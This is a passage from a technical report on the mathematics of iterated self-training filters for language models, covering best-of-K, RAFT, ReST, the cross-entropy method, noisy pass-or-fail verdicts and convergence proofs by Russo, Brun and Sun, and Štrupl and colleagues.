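The average reward has no such guarantee because a rank-based filter ignores the gaps between scores. Replacing every score r with g(r), for any strictly increasing function g, preserves the order of the answers, so the filter keeps the same samples. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011) makes this invariance a design principle for search methods, so that a method behaves the same whether it minimizes a function f or its cube. In the running example, changing the scores 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 to 1, 2, 3 and 1,000 would leave every percentage in the table the same.

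This is convenient with reward models, whose scale is largely arbitrary. Dong and colleagues subtract 4.82 from every score, mainly to stabilize a competing reinforcement learning method, and note that this doesn't affect their own ranking. A fixed-threshold filter would need its threshold lowered by the same amount, or it might keep nothing.

The noisy choice that Ferbach and colleagues study lacks this invariance. Multiplying all the scores by 15 makes the choices far less random, so they have to specify a multiplier in their experiments.

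The drawback of this invariance is that a rank-based filter cannot distinguish a real improvement from a trivial one. If the best answer to a prompt scores 0.31 and all the others score 0.30, the filter selects it just as it would if the gap were a hundred times wider. It also keeps favoring the top-ranked answers when all the answers are already good enough.

### When preferences run in circles

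Ranking requires the answers to have an order. Scores always provide one, but direct comparisons between pairs of answers may not. Suppose three judges rank answers A, B and C, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No scores can reproduce these majority preferences, and there is no best answer to converge to.

The trouble begins with the definition of the filter. When all three answers turn up in the same group, best-of-K has no winner to keep. With K = 2 the rule still works, since the developer can draw two answers and keep the one the majority prefers. Let a, b and c be the current shares of the three answers. A survives if both samples are A, or if one is A and the other is B, which has probability a² + 2ab. Since the shares sum to one, the next shares are

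a(1 + b − c), b(1 + c − a) and c(1 + a − b).

If all three shares are equal, nothing changes. Any other mixture of the three becomes more and more lopsided. Each round multiplies the product of the shares, abc, by (1 + b − c)(1 + c − a)(1 + a − b). These three factors average to one, so their product is below one unless they are all equal. The product of the shares therefore keeps shrinking.

However, the loop cycles among the three answers in widening swings instead of settling on one. From starting shares of 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C, A rises to 55% in the first round. C then overtakes A and reaches 70% in the sixth round, and B overtakes C and reaches 90% in the tenth. After that, A begins to recover because it beats B. With a limited number of samples, one answer will eventually be missing from a round. The loop then ends with whichever of the remaining two beats the other, so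 the outcome depends on chance.

*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeated best-of-K converges when the preferences come from a reward. It describes the limit as the Nash equilibrium of a game between two players who each choose a model, meaning that neither can do better by changing only their own choice. Each player tries to maximize the average logarithm of the chance that an answer from their model scores at least as high as one from the opponent's. If both models answer only from the argmax set, this chance is already 100%, so neither player can improve on it.

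(Any two models confined to the same single score also form an equilibrium of this game, which matches the fixed points of the filter. The K^t formula identifies the equilibrium that the loop actually approaches.)

The convergence proof does not cover circular preferences, because preferences that come from a reward cannot be circular. In the example with A, B and C, the equal mixture would be a natural compromise because it is the only mixture that no rival beats more than half the time, but the loop moves away from it unless it starts there.

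### The early RAFT experiments

In 2023, Dong and colleagues published RAFT (reward ranked fine-tuning), a well-known early test of the best-of-K loop. Each round applied best-of-K to 2,048 prompts. Their stated ideal is a model that always gives the highest-scoring answer.

They first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the answers that people had preferred in a collection of 112,000 conversations. They trained the reward model on the same collection, and it agreed with the human preference about 75% of the time. On test prompts, the mean reward was 0.772 before the loop and 2.180 after it with K = 8, 2.251 with K = 16 and 2.329 with K = 32. For comparison, the answers that people had preferred averaged 1.873.

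In the learning curve for K = 8, the average reward of the best of eight samples rose along with the model's own average reward, which gave the next round a better target. Both then levelled off. Runs that used slightly more random sampling but were otherwise the same took 15 to 18 rounds with K = 8 and 10 to 12 rounds with larger values of K. A run counted as finished once the reward had stayed around one level for three rounds.

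The runs plateaued before reaching the argmax. Under exact fitting, K would affect only how fast the reward rises, and all three runs would finish at the same reward, but runs with a larger K finished with a higher one. Fifteen exact rounds of best-of-8 would also be equivalent to taking the best of 8^15, or about 35 trillion, samples.

The actual runs fell short of even one exact round. Before any training, the best of eight answers from the starting model scored 2.91 on average, while the trained model reached only 2.180. These figures are not strictly comparable, because Dong and colleagues used less random sampling to test the trained model than to draw the eight answers. But in another run they used the same randomness for both, and the gap was wider, with 3.41 for the best of eight and 2.198 after training. Limited samples and imperfect fitting can stop scores from rising long before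 they reach the theoretical limit.

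## Thresholds that rise, scorers that change and rankings across prompts

Except for best-of-K, which has no sharp cutoff, every filter described so far has an effective threshold τ_t in each round, the lowest score that gets an answer into the training data. A fixed-threshold filter uses the same τ_t in every round, while a rank-based filter sets τ_t to its moving cutoff c_t. Between these extremes, a developer can raise the threshold by hand every few rounds, or let it follow the quantile for a while and then keep it fixed.

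Under exact fitting, with a scorer that never changes, one formula covers all these schedules. An answer survives t rounds only if it passes every threshold, so its score must be at least h_t, the highest threshold used so far. Leaving ties at the cutoff aside,

p_t(y) = p_0(y) / p_0(r ≥ h_t) if r(y) ≥ h_t, and 0 otherwise,

where p_0(r ≥ h_t) is the starting model's probability of scoring h_t or more. The distance from the starting model is ln( 1 / p_0(r ≥ h_t) ). Lowering the threshold later has no effect, because deleted answers cannot return. The model keeps changing only while the threshold keeps rising past scores that it still produces.

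The schedule does affect how many samples are needed, as it did with ranking. In the running example, starting with a threshold of 0.95 takes 1,000 samples per kept answer, while raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.85 to 0.95 over successive rounds produces the same model with about 30.

### A quantile with a ceiling

The cross-entropy method uses a mixed schedule. It grew out of a 1997 algorithm by Reuven Rubinstein for estimating the probability of rare events, such as a telephone network turning away a call. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) introduces the method with a network of five links of random length. The task is to estimate the probability that the shortest route between two points is longer than 2, which is about 1.3 in 100,000.

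Plain simulation wastes nearly every sample on short routes. It is more efficient to sample from a distribution that makes long routes common, and then to correct the estimate for the change. The ideal distribution for this purpose is the original one restricted to the rare event and rescaled, which is the success-conditioned distribution under another name. Fitting it directly would require many samples of the rare event, so the method approaches it in stages. With γ as the target score (here 2) and ρ as a fraction, typically between 1% and 10%, each round goes as follows:

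1. Draw samples from the current distribution and find the score that marks off the top fraction ρ.
2. Use that score as the threshold if it is below γ. Otherwise use γ.
3. Refit the distribution to the samples that meet the threshold.
4. Stop if the threshold was γ, and start again if it was lower.

The effective threshold is therefore the smaller of c_t and the preset level γ, so it rises with the model until it reaches γ, then stays there. In the network example, with 1,000 samples per round and ρ = 0.1, it was 0.575, 1.032, 1.502, 1.917 and 2.000. The exact-fitting formula for a top-tenth filter also gives five rounds for an event this rare, although the distributions in the example cannot fit the kept samples exactly. The final estimate took 3 seconds and had an error of about 3%. Plain simulation needed 100 million samples and well over an hour and a half for the same accuracy.

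In step 3, each kept sample is also weighted by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the current one. If fitting were exact, all surviving samples would have the same weight, so the weights would make no difference. When fitting is imperfect, the weights keep each round aimed at the original distribution restricted to the current level. The self-training methods in this report use no such weights, so a fitting error in one round carries over into the next.

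When fitting is exact, the capped method converges to the success-conditioned distribution for γ. When it isn't, the method converges to the closest distribution available. Varying γ covers the whole range between the fixed-threshold and rank-based filters. In the running example with a top-tenth filter, a cap of 0.7 gives the fixed-threshold filter from the first round. A cap of 0.85 stops the loop after two rounds, with 90% of answers scoring 0.9 and 10% scoring 1.0. A cap of 1.0 lets the rank-based filter run to its end.

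De Boer and colleagues also describe a version for optimization, where nobody knows the best achievable score in advance. It has no preset level, so the threshold is c_t in every round. It also drops the weights, because the starting distribution is arbitrary. The user stops it once the cutoff has stayed the same for several rounds. In one demonstration, the method searches for a hidden string of ten binary digits and scores each guess by the number of digits it gets right. With 50 guesses per round and ρ = 0.1, the cutoff went from 7 to 9 to 10, and the third refit put all the probability on the hidden string. They report that in many applications the distribution ended up on a single answer, which agrees with the limit of exact ranking whenever the argmax set has one member.

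The method keeps every sample that ties at the cutoff, whereas the rank-based filter defined earlier keeps a random subset of them, and this difference can change the limit. In the running example with ρ = 0.1, the first round would keep all 11% of the answers that score 0.8 or more. Only 9.1% of the new model's answers then score above 0.8, so the top-tenth cutoff is 0.8, every sample meets it, and the loop stalls at the same distribution as the fixed threshold of 0.7. (With a limited number of samples, a tenth or more would eventually score above 0.8 by chance, and the loop would move on.) Coarse scores with many ties make such stalls more likely.

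### ReST's rising thresholds

ReST, the translation method of Gulcehre and colleagues, raises its thresholds to hand-picked values, mostly without drawing new samples. It starts from a model trained on human translations and alternates between two kinds of step.

In a Grow step, the current model writes many translations of each training sentence. The developers add the original human translations to this batch, and a reward model scores everything. In an Improve step, they keep only the translations that score above a threshold and fine-tune the model on them. They then raise the threshold and fine-tune again on what remains of the same batch. The newest model generates another batch only after several Improve steps.

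The full list of thresholds was 0.0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, for rewards between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.0 means training on the whole batch, and shorter runs skipped the lowest values. All the thresholds used between one Grow step and the next filter the same fixed batch. The first must exceed the batch's average score, so it depends partly on the current model. As the model improves, that average rises and the lowest thresholds become unusable.

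Under exact fitting, only the last threshold applied to a fixed batch would affect the result, because the translations scoring above 0.99 are a subset of those scoring above 0.8. Gulcehre and colleagues raise the threshold gradually for practical reasons. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so they want to use each batch several times, and models overfit quickly to the small sets that pass a high threshold. They therefore continue from the previous model at each step, with a lower learning rate.

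Filtering one batch repeatedly also cannot produce an answer that the batch does not contain. In the running example, a batch of 100 samples from the starting model includes an answer scoring 1.0 about 10% of the time. After one exact round with a threshold of 0.7, a new batch of 100 includes one about 60% of the time.

The most complete results are for German-to-English translation, with 100 candidate translations per sentence, or 16 million per batch. The averages below are on a scale of 0 to 100 and come from sentences outside the training set:

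| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One batch, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One batch, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two batches, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 71.6 |

Training on the unfiltered batch added one point, and the rising thresholds added another 5.9 without new samples. The second batch added 5.3 more but doubled the number of samples. On an English-to-Chinese dataset, where the first batch had 1,000 candidates per sentence, a second batch added only 0.8.

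These averages are far from the exact-fitting prediction. The last of the four Improve steps uses a threshold of 0.99, so every translation in its training set scored above 99 on the table's scale, yet the trained model averaged 77.8. Part of the gap may come from testing on new sentences, and some probably comes from the model's small size (six layers).

The trained models also did well when the developers sampled several translations and returned the highest-scoring one. The best ReST model needed fewer than ten samples to match the supervised model's best of 200. The comparison with PPO is less clear-cut than the rewards suggest. PPO had about as much training data as ReST with one batch, but its BLEU score fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. BLEU measures overlap with human reference translations.

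Human raters scored translations from 0 to 6 and preferred every version of ReST to the supervised model. However, they rated training on a single batch highest, even though further batches kept raising the reward. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the reward model becomes less reliable as the translations become less like those it learned from. They suggest collecting human ratings of the newest translations and retraining the reward model between batches.

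### What later methods kept

ReST-EM, the pass-or-fail method of Singh and colleagues, kept the alternation between sampling a large batch and fine-tuning on the filtered part. It dropped the rising thresholds, which make no difference when scores are pass-or-fail, and removed the human-written answers from the batch. It also restarts from the base model in each round, which has some independent support. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) found that training from a model already fine-tuned on the task reached, on average, 96% of the performance of training from the base model, a modest difference on one kind of task.

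*B-STaR* (2024) also uses a moving threshold but sets it automatically. In every round, it chooses the reward threshold and sampling randomness that together maximize a measure of balance between exploring varied answers and exploiting the reward. It estimates this measure on a small subset of the training problems (600 for mathematics). The threshold therefore follows neither a preset list nor a fixed quantile. Gulcehre and colleagues had already noted that the best-of-K method RAFT is the case of their own scheme with one Improve step per batch and a threshold at a fixed quantile.

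### The same number on a different scale

Retraining the reward model, as the ReST experiments suggest, has a side effect. The developer may leave τ at 0.7 throughout, but 0.7 on the new scorer need not demand the same quality as 0.7 on the old one. If r_t is the scorer in round t, the pass set in that round is

A_t = the answers with r_t(y) ≥ τ,

and under exact fitting an answer survives only if it belongs to every pass set so far. The argument that one round is enough fails as soon as a new scorer rejects something that the old one accepted.

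Suppose the developer in the running example retrains the scorer after the first round, and the new scorer rates every answer 0.15 lower. Answers that used to score 0.8 now score 0.65 and fail, just as they would if the threshold had risen to 0.85. If the new scorer instead rates every answer 0.15 higher, nothing changes, because the model no longer produces the answers that would newly pass. Under exact fitting, then, retraining the scorer can only tighten the filter. If the scorers disagree enough, no answer passes all of them and the developer runs out of training data.

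A developer can guard against a simple shift in scores by rescoring a fixed set of answers with each new scorer and adjusting τ so that the same answers pass. This works only if the new scorer ranks those answers in the same order as the old one.

The scale can also move when the scorer isn't retrained. Developers often standardize scores in each round by subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The rule "keep everything above 1" then keeps outputs more than one standard deviation above the current model's average, so the threshold stays at 1 while the cutoff in raw scores changes. In the running example, that cutoff is 0.52 in the first round, 0.84 in the second and 0.94 in the third. The model reaches the argmax set in three rounds, as it does when the developer keeps the top tenth.

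### When the model is its own scorer

Some methods use the language model to score its own answers instead of a separate reward model. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simple version in which an answer's reward is its log-probability under the current model, so the scorer changes whenever the model does.

Their training step is not a filter. It maximizes the average reward minus a KL penalty, of weight β, for moving away from the current model. With exact fitting the solution is

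p_(t+1)(y) is proportional to p_t(y)^(1 + 1/β).

If β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. A model that gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time will give the first answer 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three, whether or not that answer is correct.

Fu and colleagues prove that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. They measure how poor the start is by how little probability the model gives to its own most likely answer, and they count a failure when that probability is one half or less. The theorem therefore explains how such a model becomes consistent, but it does not ensure accuracy unless the model's most likely answers were already good.

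With this reward, a fixed threshold can stop removing answers after one round. If four answers have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a threshold of 15% removes the last one, and rescaling raises the others to 44%, 33% and 22%. These are all further above the threshold than before, so the filter removes nothing more. The threshold has become less strict, since 15% under the new model corresponds to 13.5% under the old one. A filter that ranks answers by the same reward would continue until only the most likely answer remained.

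### Preferences that follow the model

Human judges may change as well. Someone who sees thousands of generated pictures may come to like what the generator produces. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, build this feedback into the loop with noisy user choices from the previous section. They describe each output by a list of features (a vector of length 1) and the users' taste by another vector, w_t. The reward is the inner product of the two, which is larger the more closely the output matches the taste. After each round,

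w_(t+1) = (1 − β) w_t + β × (average features of the new model's outputs),

where β is now the speed at which tastes adapt.

With fixed preferences, the loop moves toward the argmax set. When preferences adapt, each output has its own fixed point, where the model produces only that output and users' preferences match it perfectly. Wei and colleagues prove that the loop converges to one of these points if the starting model and preferences are both close enough to it and no other output has identical features. There is therefore no longer a single argmax set that the loop moves toward, and the outcome depends on where it starts.

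A rising score is poor evidence of improvement in such a system. For example, a model might produce two kinds of pictures that share no features, and users might score the first kind 0.6 and the second 0.5. A threshold of 0.55 leaves only the first kind after one round. If users' tastes then adapt at β = 0.01, the first kind's score rises to about 0.67 over 20 rounds, although the pictures are no better than before.

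The experiments used CIFAR-10, the same set of small photographs as the earlier work on user choices. In each of 20 rounds, the generator produced 10,000 pictures and trained on 5,000 selected ones. When users initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. Cats came to dominate in the same way when users initially preferred them.

This confirms that the outcome depends on the initial taste, but a fixed taste for airplanes would also have filled the output with airplanes. Tastes adapted at β = 0.01, so after 20 rounds the initial taste still made up 82% of the current one. Faster and slower adaptation led to similar lock-in, which makes it hard to say how much the feedback contributed.

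Wei and colleagues prove that with a large enough share of real data in training, there is only one equilibrium, which the loop reaches from any start. When 90% of each training batch consisted of real photographs, all ten classes stayed near their original shares, whatever taste the users began with. The theorem's condition is much stricter than this experiment needed, since at the same settings it would allow generated data to make up only about one part in ten billion, rather than 10%.

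### Ranking within a prompt or across prompts

The formulas so far cover a single prompt. With many prompts, the developer must also decide whether to compare an answer with other answers to the same prompt or with everything in the batch. Lambert describes both options for ranking. The first keeps the best answer to each prompt, and the second pools all the prompt-answer pairs and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

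The choice matters because a reward model's scores may not be comparable across prompts. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, using only the difference between the two scores. Suppose that the reward is

r(x, y) = s(x, y) + b(x),

where s is the quality of the answer and b is an offset that depends only on the prompt. The offset cancels in every comparison between two answers to the same prompt, so the training data do nothing to pin it down.

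Take two prompts, A and B, with four equally common answers each. The answers are equally good for both prompts, but the reward model adds 1.0 to everything written for prompt A:

| Quality of the answer | Score for prompt A | Score for prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

A fixed threshold of 1.0 keeps all four answers to prompt A and none to prompt B. Pooling the eight answers and keeping the top half gives the same result. The average quality of the kept answers is 0.5, the same as before filtering, so both filters favor prompt A without favoring better answers. Keeping the top half within each prompt selects the answers of quality 0.6 and 0.8 for both prompts, which raises the average to 0.7.

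More rounds do not help the pooled filter. The developer chooses the prompts, so the next batch again contains as many answers to B as to A, with the same result. If the pooled filter keeps only the top quarter, it selects among the answers to A, and after two rounds the model gives only the best one. Answers to A still fill the whole quota after that, so B never contributes training data, and its answers stay the same unless training on A happens to help with B. A pooled ranking can therefore stop improving the model while the answers to some prompts still differ in score, which cannot happen when the developer ranks within each prompt.

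The problem also occurs in subtler forms without any offset. In Lambert's example with five prompts, the five highest scores overall include two answers to one prompt and none to another, whose best answer scores only 0.6. Leaving that prompt out keeps the model from learning bad answers if all its answers really are bad, but wastes a useful example if the reward model just scores that prompt harshly.

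Gulcehre and colleagues compared these approaches for translation, using either a single threshold for all sentences or the top percentiles for each source sentence. The reward rose with the percentile and levelled off after the 90th, and the two approaches generally gave similar results. Differences between sentences evidently mattered little there. However, they used the same reward model for filtering and evaluation, so the comparison cannot show whether an offset distorted both.

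They also tested a threshold between the mean and the highest score for each sentence:

τ(x) = g × (highest score for x) + (1 − g) × (mean score for x),

with g between 0 and 1. An offset raises both terms equally, so it cancels here too. For g = 0.5, the thresholds in the two-prompt example are 1.65 for A and 0.65 for B, and each prompt keeps its best answer. Unlike a ranking, this rule takes the gaps between scores into account, so it keeps fewer answers when one of them stands far above the rest. Its results in the translation experiments were similar to those of the percentile rule.

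A pass-or-fail check avoids the offset problem, because a correct answer scores 1 on every prompt. It can still overrepresent easy prompts in the training data. If the model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10%, and the developer samples both equally often, the easy problem contributes nine times as many training examples. Best-of-K would take one example from each.

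## Why a pass-or-fail filter can keep climbing when outcomes are noisy

With exact fitting, a fixed-threshold filter has no further effect after one round because an answer that passes once will always pass. But many real verdicts can change from one trial to the next. A language model acting as a judge may accept an essay on one reading and reject it on the next. A web-search agent may fail today with queries that worked yesterday because a page did not load. The same filter then keeps selecting in every round, favoring the outputs that pass most reliably.

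### When the same output can pass or fail

Let s(y) be the probability that output y passes, with a fresh verdict each time the model produces it. The filter keeps a share s(y) of the samples of y, so the kept samples have the distribution

f_t(y) = p_t(y) s(y) / Z_t, where Z_t = Σ p_t(y) s(y) is the pass rate.

Exact fitting makes this the next model. Applying the same step t times gives

p_t(y) = p_0(y) s(y)^t / (Z_0 Z_1 … Z_(t−1)).

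So after t rounds, p_t(y) is proportional to p_0(y) s(y)^t, where s(y) is the probability that output y passes. Each round multiplies the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by the ratio of their pass probabilities, and the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to the outputs most likely to pass. If s(y) is always 0 or 1, the distribution stops changing after one round, as before. The formula is the same as for weighting every sample by a graded reward, because keeping an output 80% of the time has the same average effect as always keeping it with a weight of 0.8.

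Suppose a judge passes correct answers 90% of the time and wrong answers 10% of the time, and the starting model is right 10% of the time. Each round multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by nine, so the share of correct answers goes from 10% to 50%, 90% and 98.8%. The pass rate climbs from 18% toward a limit of 90%, because the judge rejects a tenth of the correct answers.

The share of correct answers keeps climbing only if each text is judged again every time it comes up. If the developer stored the first verdict on each text and reused it, the first round would still raise the share of correct answers to 50%, but the other half of the surviving texts would be wrong answers with a stored pass, and later rounds would never remove them.

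A developer can also get the effect of k rounds in a single round by keeping only outputs that pass k independent judgements. An output passes all k with probability s(y)^k, so this produces the same model as k ordinary rounds. With the judge above, requiring three passes takes about 14 samples per kept answer, whereas three ordinary rounds take about nine in total.

(For a noisy pass-or-fail verdict, ranking makes no difference as long as the fraction kept is no larger than the pass rate. The top fraction is then a random subset of the passes, which has the same distribution as all of them.)

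The distance from the starting model now grows over many rounds instead of all at once. If m is the starting model's probability of producing one of the most reliable outputs, the distance approaches ln(1/m). The most reliable outputs may not be the best, because a wrong answer that the judge always passes will displace a correct one that passes 90% of the time. A later section covers this problem.

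### A slow case

How fast the loop climbs depends on how much the pass probabilities differ. Russo illustrates this with a two-armed bandit, a standard problem of choosing between two slot machines ("arms") with different chances of paying out. Arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.495 and arm 2 with probability 0.505, and the starting policy (the rule for choosing) picks each half the time.

After one round, the policy picks arm 2 with probability 0.505. The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes only 1% of the gap to the best possible rate. Nearly half the successes came from the worse arm, so a policy that imitates successes still picks that arm nearly half the time.

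Further rounds multiply the odds of arm 2 by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. To put 99% of the probability on arm 2, the odds must reach 99 to 1, which takes

t = ln 99 / ln(0.505/0.495) ≈ 229.7,

or 230 rounds. Comparing the two success rates directly would be much quicker. About 45,000 pulls of each arm would be enough for the difference to stand out at three standard errors, and one could then always pick arm 2. The shortcut of demanding several passes is hopeless here, because fewer than one sample in 10^68 would pass 230 times in a row.

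### Russo's identity

Russo's main result explains why the first round in this example achieves so little. It concerns the success-conditioned policy, which chooses each action as often as the starting policy chose it in successful attempts. For a single choice, Bayes' rule gives

p_1(a) = p_0(a) s(a) / Z_0,

which is the filter's update with actions in place of outputs. Russo measures the change in policy with the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another:

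χ²(p ‖ p_0) = Σ p_0(a) ( p(a)/p_0(a) − 1 )².

For the new policy, p_1(a)/p_0(a) is s(a)/Z_0, so the divergence, which measures how much the policy changed, is the variance of s(a)/Z_0. This variance is the action-influence introduced earlier, and it also equals the proportional gain in the success rate. In the bandit example, all three quantities are 0.0001.

The identity also makes the update the best one possible within a limited distance. For any policy p, the proportional gain over the starting policy is

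Σ p_0(a) ( p(a)/p_0(a) − 1 ) ( s(a)/Z_0 − 1 ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the square root of χ²(p ‖ p_0) times the square root of the action-influence. So if we only allow policies whose divergence from p_0 is no larger than the action-influence, the gain is at most the action-influence, and p_1 achieves this maximum. In optimization, this set of allowed policies is called a trust region. In most methods that use one, the user chooses its size, but here the data determine it.

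Russo proves that this also holds for sequences of choices. At every state, meaning everything the policy can observe when it chooses, three quantities are equal: the expected advantage of the new choice over the old, the policy change, and the action-influence. The chance of success from each state rises by at least that proportion because later choices improve too, so exact success conditioning never makes a policy worse.

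Russo calls the method conservative, partly because the chi-squared divergence heavily penalizes making a rare action common. If the starting policy takes an action once in a million tries, a chi-squared limit of 1 lets its probability rise to about 0.1%, while a KL limit of 1 nat lets it rise to about 9.5%. But the size of the region matters as much as its shape, and the update is small only when the choices barely affect the outcome. With a deterministic check and a pass rate of one in a thousand, the action-influence is 999, and one round moves the policy entirely to the passing answers.

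The identity is useful in practice because a developer can compute the policy change from the two models' probabilities, without collecting new attempts or verdicts. If training has hardly changed the model, the developer can expect little improvement. Russo leaves open how well this diagnostic works in large-scale training, where the fitted model only approximates the success-conditioned one.

### Writing text and acting in the world

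In text generation, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text. The only randomness in generating the text therefore comes from the model's own sampling. If the model reproduces the token choices found in successful texts, it reproduces the distribution of those texts, and all of them pass again if the check is deterministic.

An agent that acts in a random environment may still fail after it is trained to imitate its successful runs. In the successful runs of a web-search agent, for example, the pages it needed were usually available. Training on those runs can teach the agent to make the same queries, but it doesn't make the pages more likely to load. Russo notes that people often confuse the states that appear in successful runs with the states that the success-conditioned policy will encounter. Successful runs reflect both good choices and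 good luck, and the policy reproduces only the choices.

The difference also affects how much fitting errors change performance. Let Δ be the fitted model's training loss minus the lowest possible loss. Russo bounds the resulting difference in success probability by √(MΔ/2), where M measures the mismatch between those two groups of states. For text generation M = 1, so a model whose loss is 0.02 above the minimum has a success rate within 10 percentage points of the ideal. In a random environment M can be much larger, so a good fit to the successful runs guarantees less.

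Even when the correctness check is deterministic, the choice of prompts can act as a random environment, because the same habit succeeds on some problems and fails on others. Suppose a model sometimes checks its arithmetic and sometimes doesn't, and cannot tell in advance which problems need it. If the model gets 80% of problems right when it checks and 60% when it doesn't, each round of filtering multiplies the odds of checking by 4/3. Starting from equal shares, the model checks 57% of the time after one round, 64% after two and 70% after three. This may be one reason why real loops with reliable correctness checks improve for more than one round. The one-round proof doesn't cover this case, because it lets the model fit each prompt separately.

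### Does the climb reach the top?

Russo proved that no round can make an exactly fitted policy worse, but left open whether repeated rounds reach the best policy. The method never forces the policy to explore, so progress might stall. Brun and Sun later proved that the success probability converges to the best achievable with actions the starting policy sometimes takes.

The argument is short for a single choice. Write s* for the highest pass probability and m for the starting probability of choosing an action that has it. The formula for p_t shows that the product of the pass rates so far is an average over the starting policy:

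Z_0 Z_1 … Z_t = Σ p_0(a) s(a)^(t+1) ≥ m (s*)^(t+1).

The pass rate never falls, so the latest one, Z_t, is at least as high as all the others, and its power Z_t^(t+1) is at least their product. Taking roots gives

Z_t ≥ s* m^(1/(t+1)).

As t grows, m^(1/(t+1)) approaches 1 however small m is, so Z_t approaches s*. A rare action delays the loop but cannot stop it, as long as the action's starting probability is above zero.

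Sequences of choices are harder to analyze because the value of an action depends on what the policy does next. An action that looks poor now may be the best once later choices improve. Brun and Sun first show that the values of all actions rise from round to round and approach limits. In late rounds the values are nearly constant, so the argument for a single choice applies approximately at each state. The limiting policy therefore takes the best available action at every state.

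The theorem requires a finite number of states and actions, and it excludes processes that can collect reward forever. The starting policy must also have some chance of success from every state where the process continues. States where it has no chance can count as failures, but the loop then never learns to succeed from them, even if a better policy could. The update uses the exact value of each action, so the theorem does not cover limited samples or imperfect fitting.

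The theorem for a single choice also gives an explicit rate. With s_2 as the second-highest pass probability, the success rate is within ε of the best after

ln( (1 − m)/(m ε) ) / ln(s*/s_2) or ln(1/m)/ε rounds,

whichever is smaller. The first number grows only logarithmically as the target gets stricter, but it becomes very large if the two best actions are nearly equal. The second does not depend on their ratio. In the bandit example, putting 99% on arm 2 leaves a gap of 0.0001. The two formulas guarantee that gap after 461 and 6,932 rounds, and the true number is 230, so the better guarantee is too high by a factor of two.

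The convergence rate for sequences of choices is much weaker. It applies when the discount factor γ is below 1, which makes a reward worth less the later it arrives. The number of rounds needed is at most proportional to (1/ε)^p, where ε is the permitted error and the exponent p depends on the problem. If γ = 0.9 and the starting policy has an action worth at least 0.5 in every state, on a scale where no value exceeds 1, Brun and Sun's simplest formula gives an exponent of about 98. Halving ε would then multiply the bound by about 2^98. The bound shows that the loop eventually converges, but it is useless for planning a training run. Brun and Sun note that their bounds describe the worst case and that typical problems may converge faster. Standard planning methods need a number of rounds proportional only to ln(1/ε), although they too require known or estimated action values.

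### The earlier proof for reward-weighted regression

Štrupl and colleagues had already published a closely related convergence proof for reward-weighted regression, a reinforcement learning method that weights each action by the total reward that followed it and then fits the policy to the weighted data. They show that, with exact fitting, an action's new probability is its old probability times its expected reward, divided by the average expected reward. This is the success-conditioning update when the reward is success. They prove that repeating it leads to an optimal policy.

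Neither theorem covers every case the other does. Štrupl and colleagues allow continuous states and actions, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, whereas Brun and Sun require finite sets. But the main proof by Štrupl and colleagues needs every reward to be strictly positive and the starting policy to give every action a nonzero probability. A pass-or-fail process violates the first condition because it gives zero reward for a failure and for any step before the end.

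A developer can get around this by adding a constant to every reward, but doing so slows the loop. Adding 1 in the bandit example changes the expected rewards to 1.495 and 1.505, which are proportionally much closer, so the loop needs 690 rounds instead of 230 to put 99% probability on the better arm. Brun and Sun don't need the shift because they require only that success be possible from each state.

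The proofs also give different guarantees about speed. For finite problems, Štrupl and colleagues show that the remaining error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, but they don't limit how long this takes to begin. Brun and Sun count from the first round, which is why their general bound is so loose. Štrupl and colleagues also ran a small demonstration in which an agent had to cross a grid of four rooms to reach a goal in the opposite corner. The average error over 100 random starting policies fell smoothly toward zero. This confirms the mathematics but does not test the method with noisy data, because the demonstration used reliable estimates of the action values.

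### Selecting for luck

So far the verdict has been a pass or a fail, and passing more often has been the goal. When a filter turns noisy scores into verdicts, the two can come apart. If the score of an output varies from one attempt to the next, then

s(y) = the probability that y scores at or above τ,

and the loop converges to the output most likely to clear the threshold, whatever its average score.

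Russo illustrates this with 100 arms. Ninety-nine average 0.5, but their scores mostly fall near 0 or near 1, more so for some arms than for others. The last arm averages 0.9 and usually scores close to that. The starting policy picks all arms equally often. As a baseline, Russo uses what he calls faithful labels, where an attempt that scores 0.9 passes with probability 0.9. An arm's pass probability is then its average score, so filtering on these labels favors the arm with the highest average.

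From Russo's distributions, one can work out how the share of the good arm changes in the first round:

| Rule for passing | Good arm passes | Other arms pass, on average | Good arm's share after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful labels | 90% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Score of at least 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Score of at least 0.99 | 1.5% | 7% | 0.2% |

The threshold of 0.8 beats the faithful labels because it separates the good arm from the others more sharply. At a threshold of 0.99, the good arm rarely passes because its scores cluster around 0.9, while the erratic arms often score very close to 1. The policy then picks the good arm less than 1% of the time, which was its starting rate.

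Russo expresses this trade-off as an identity. The first-round gain from filtering on a proxy, divided by the gain from filtering on faithful labels, equals

√( proxy action-influence / true action-influence ) × correlation,

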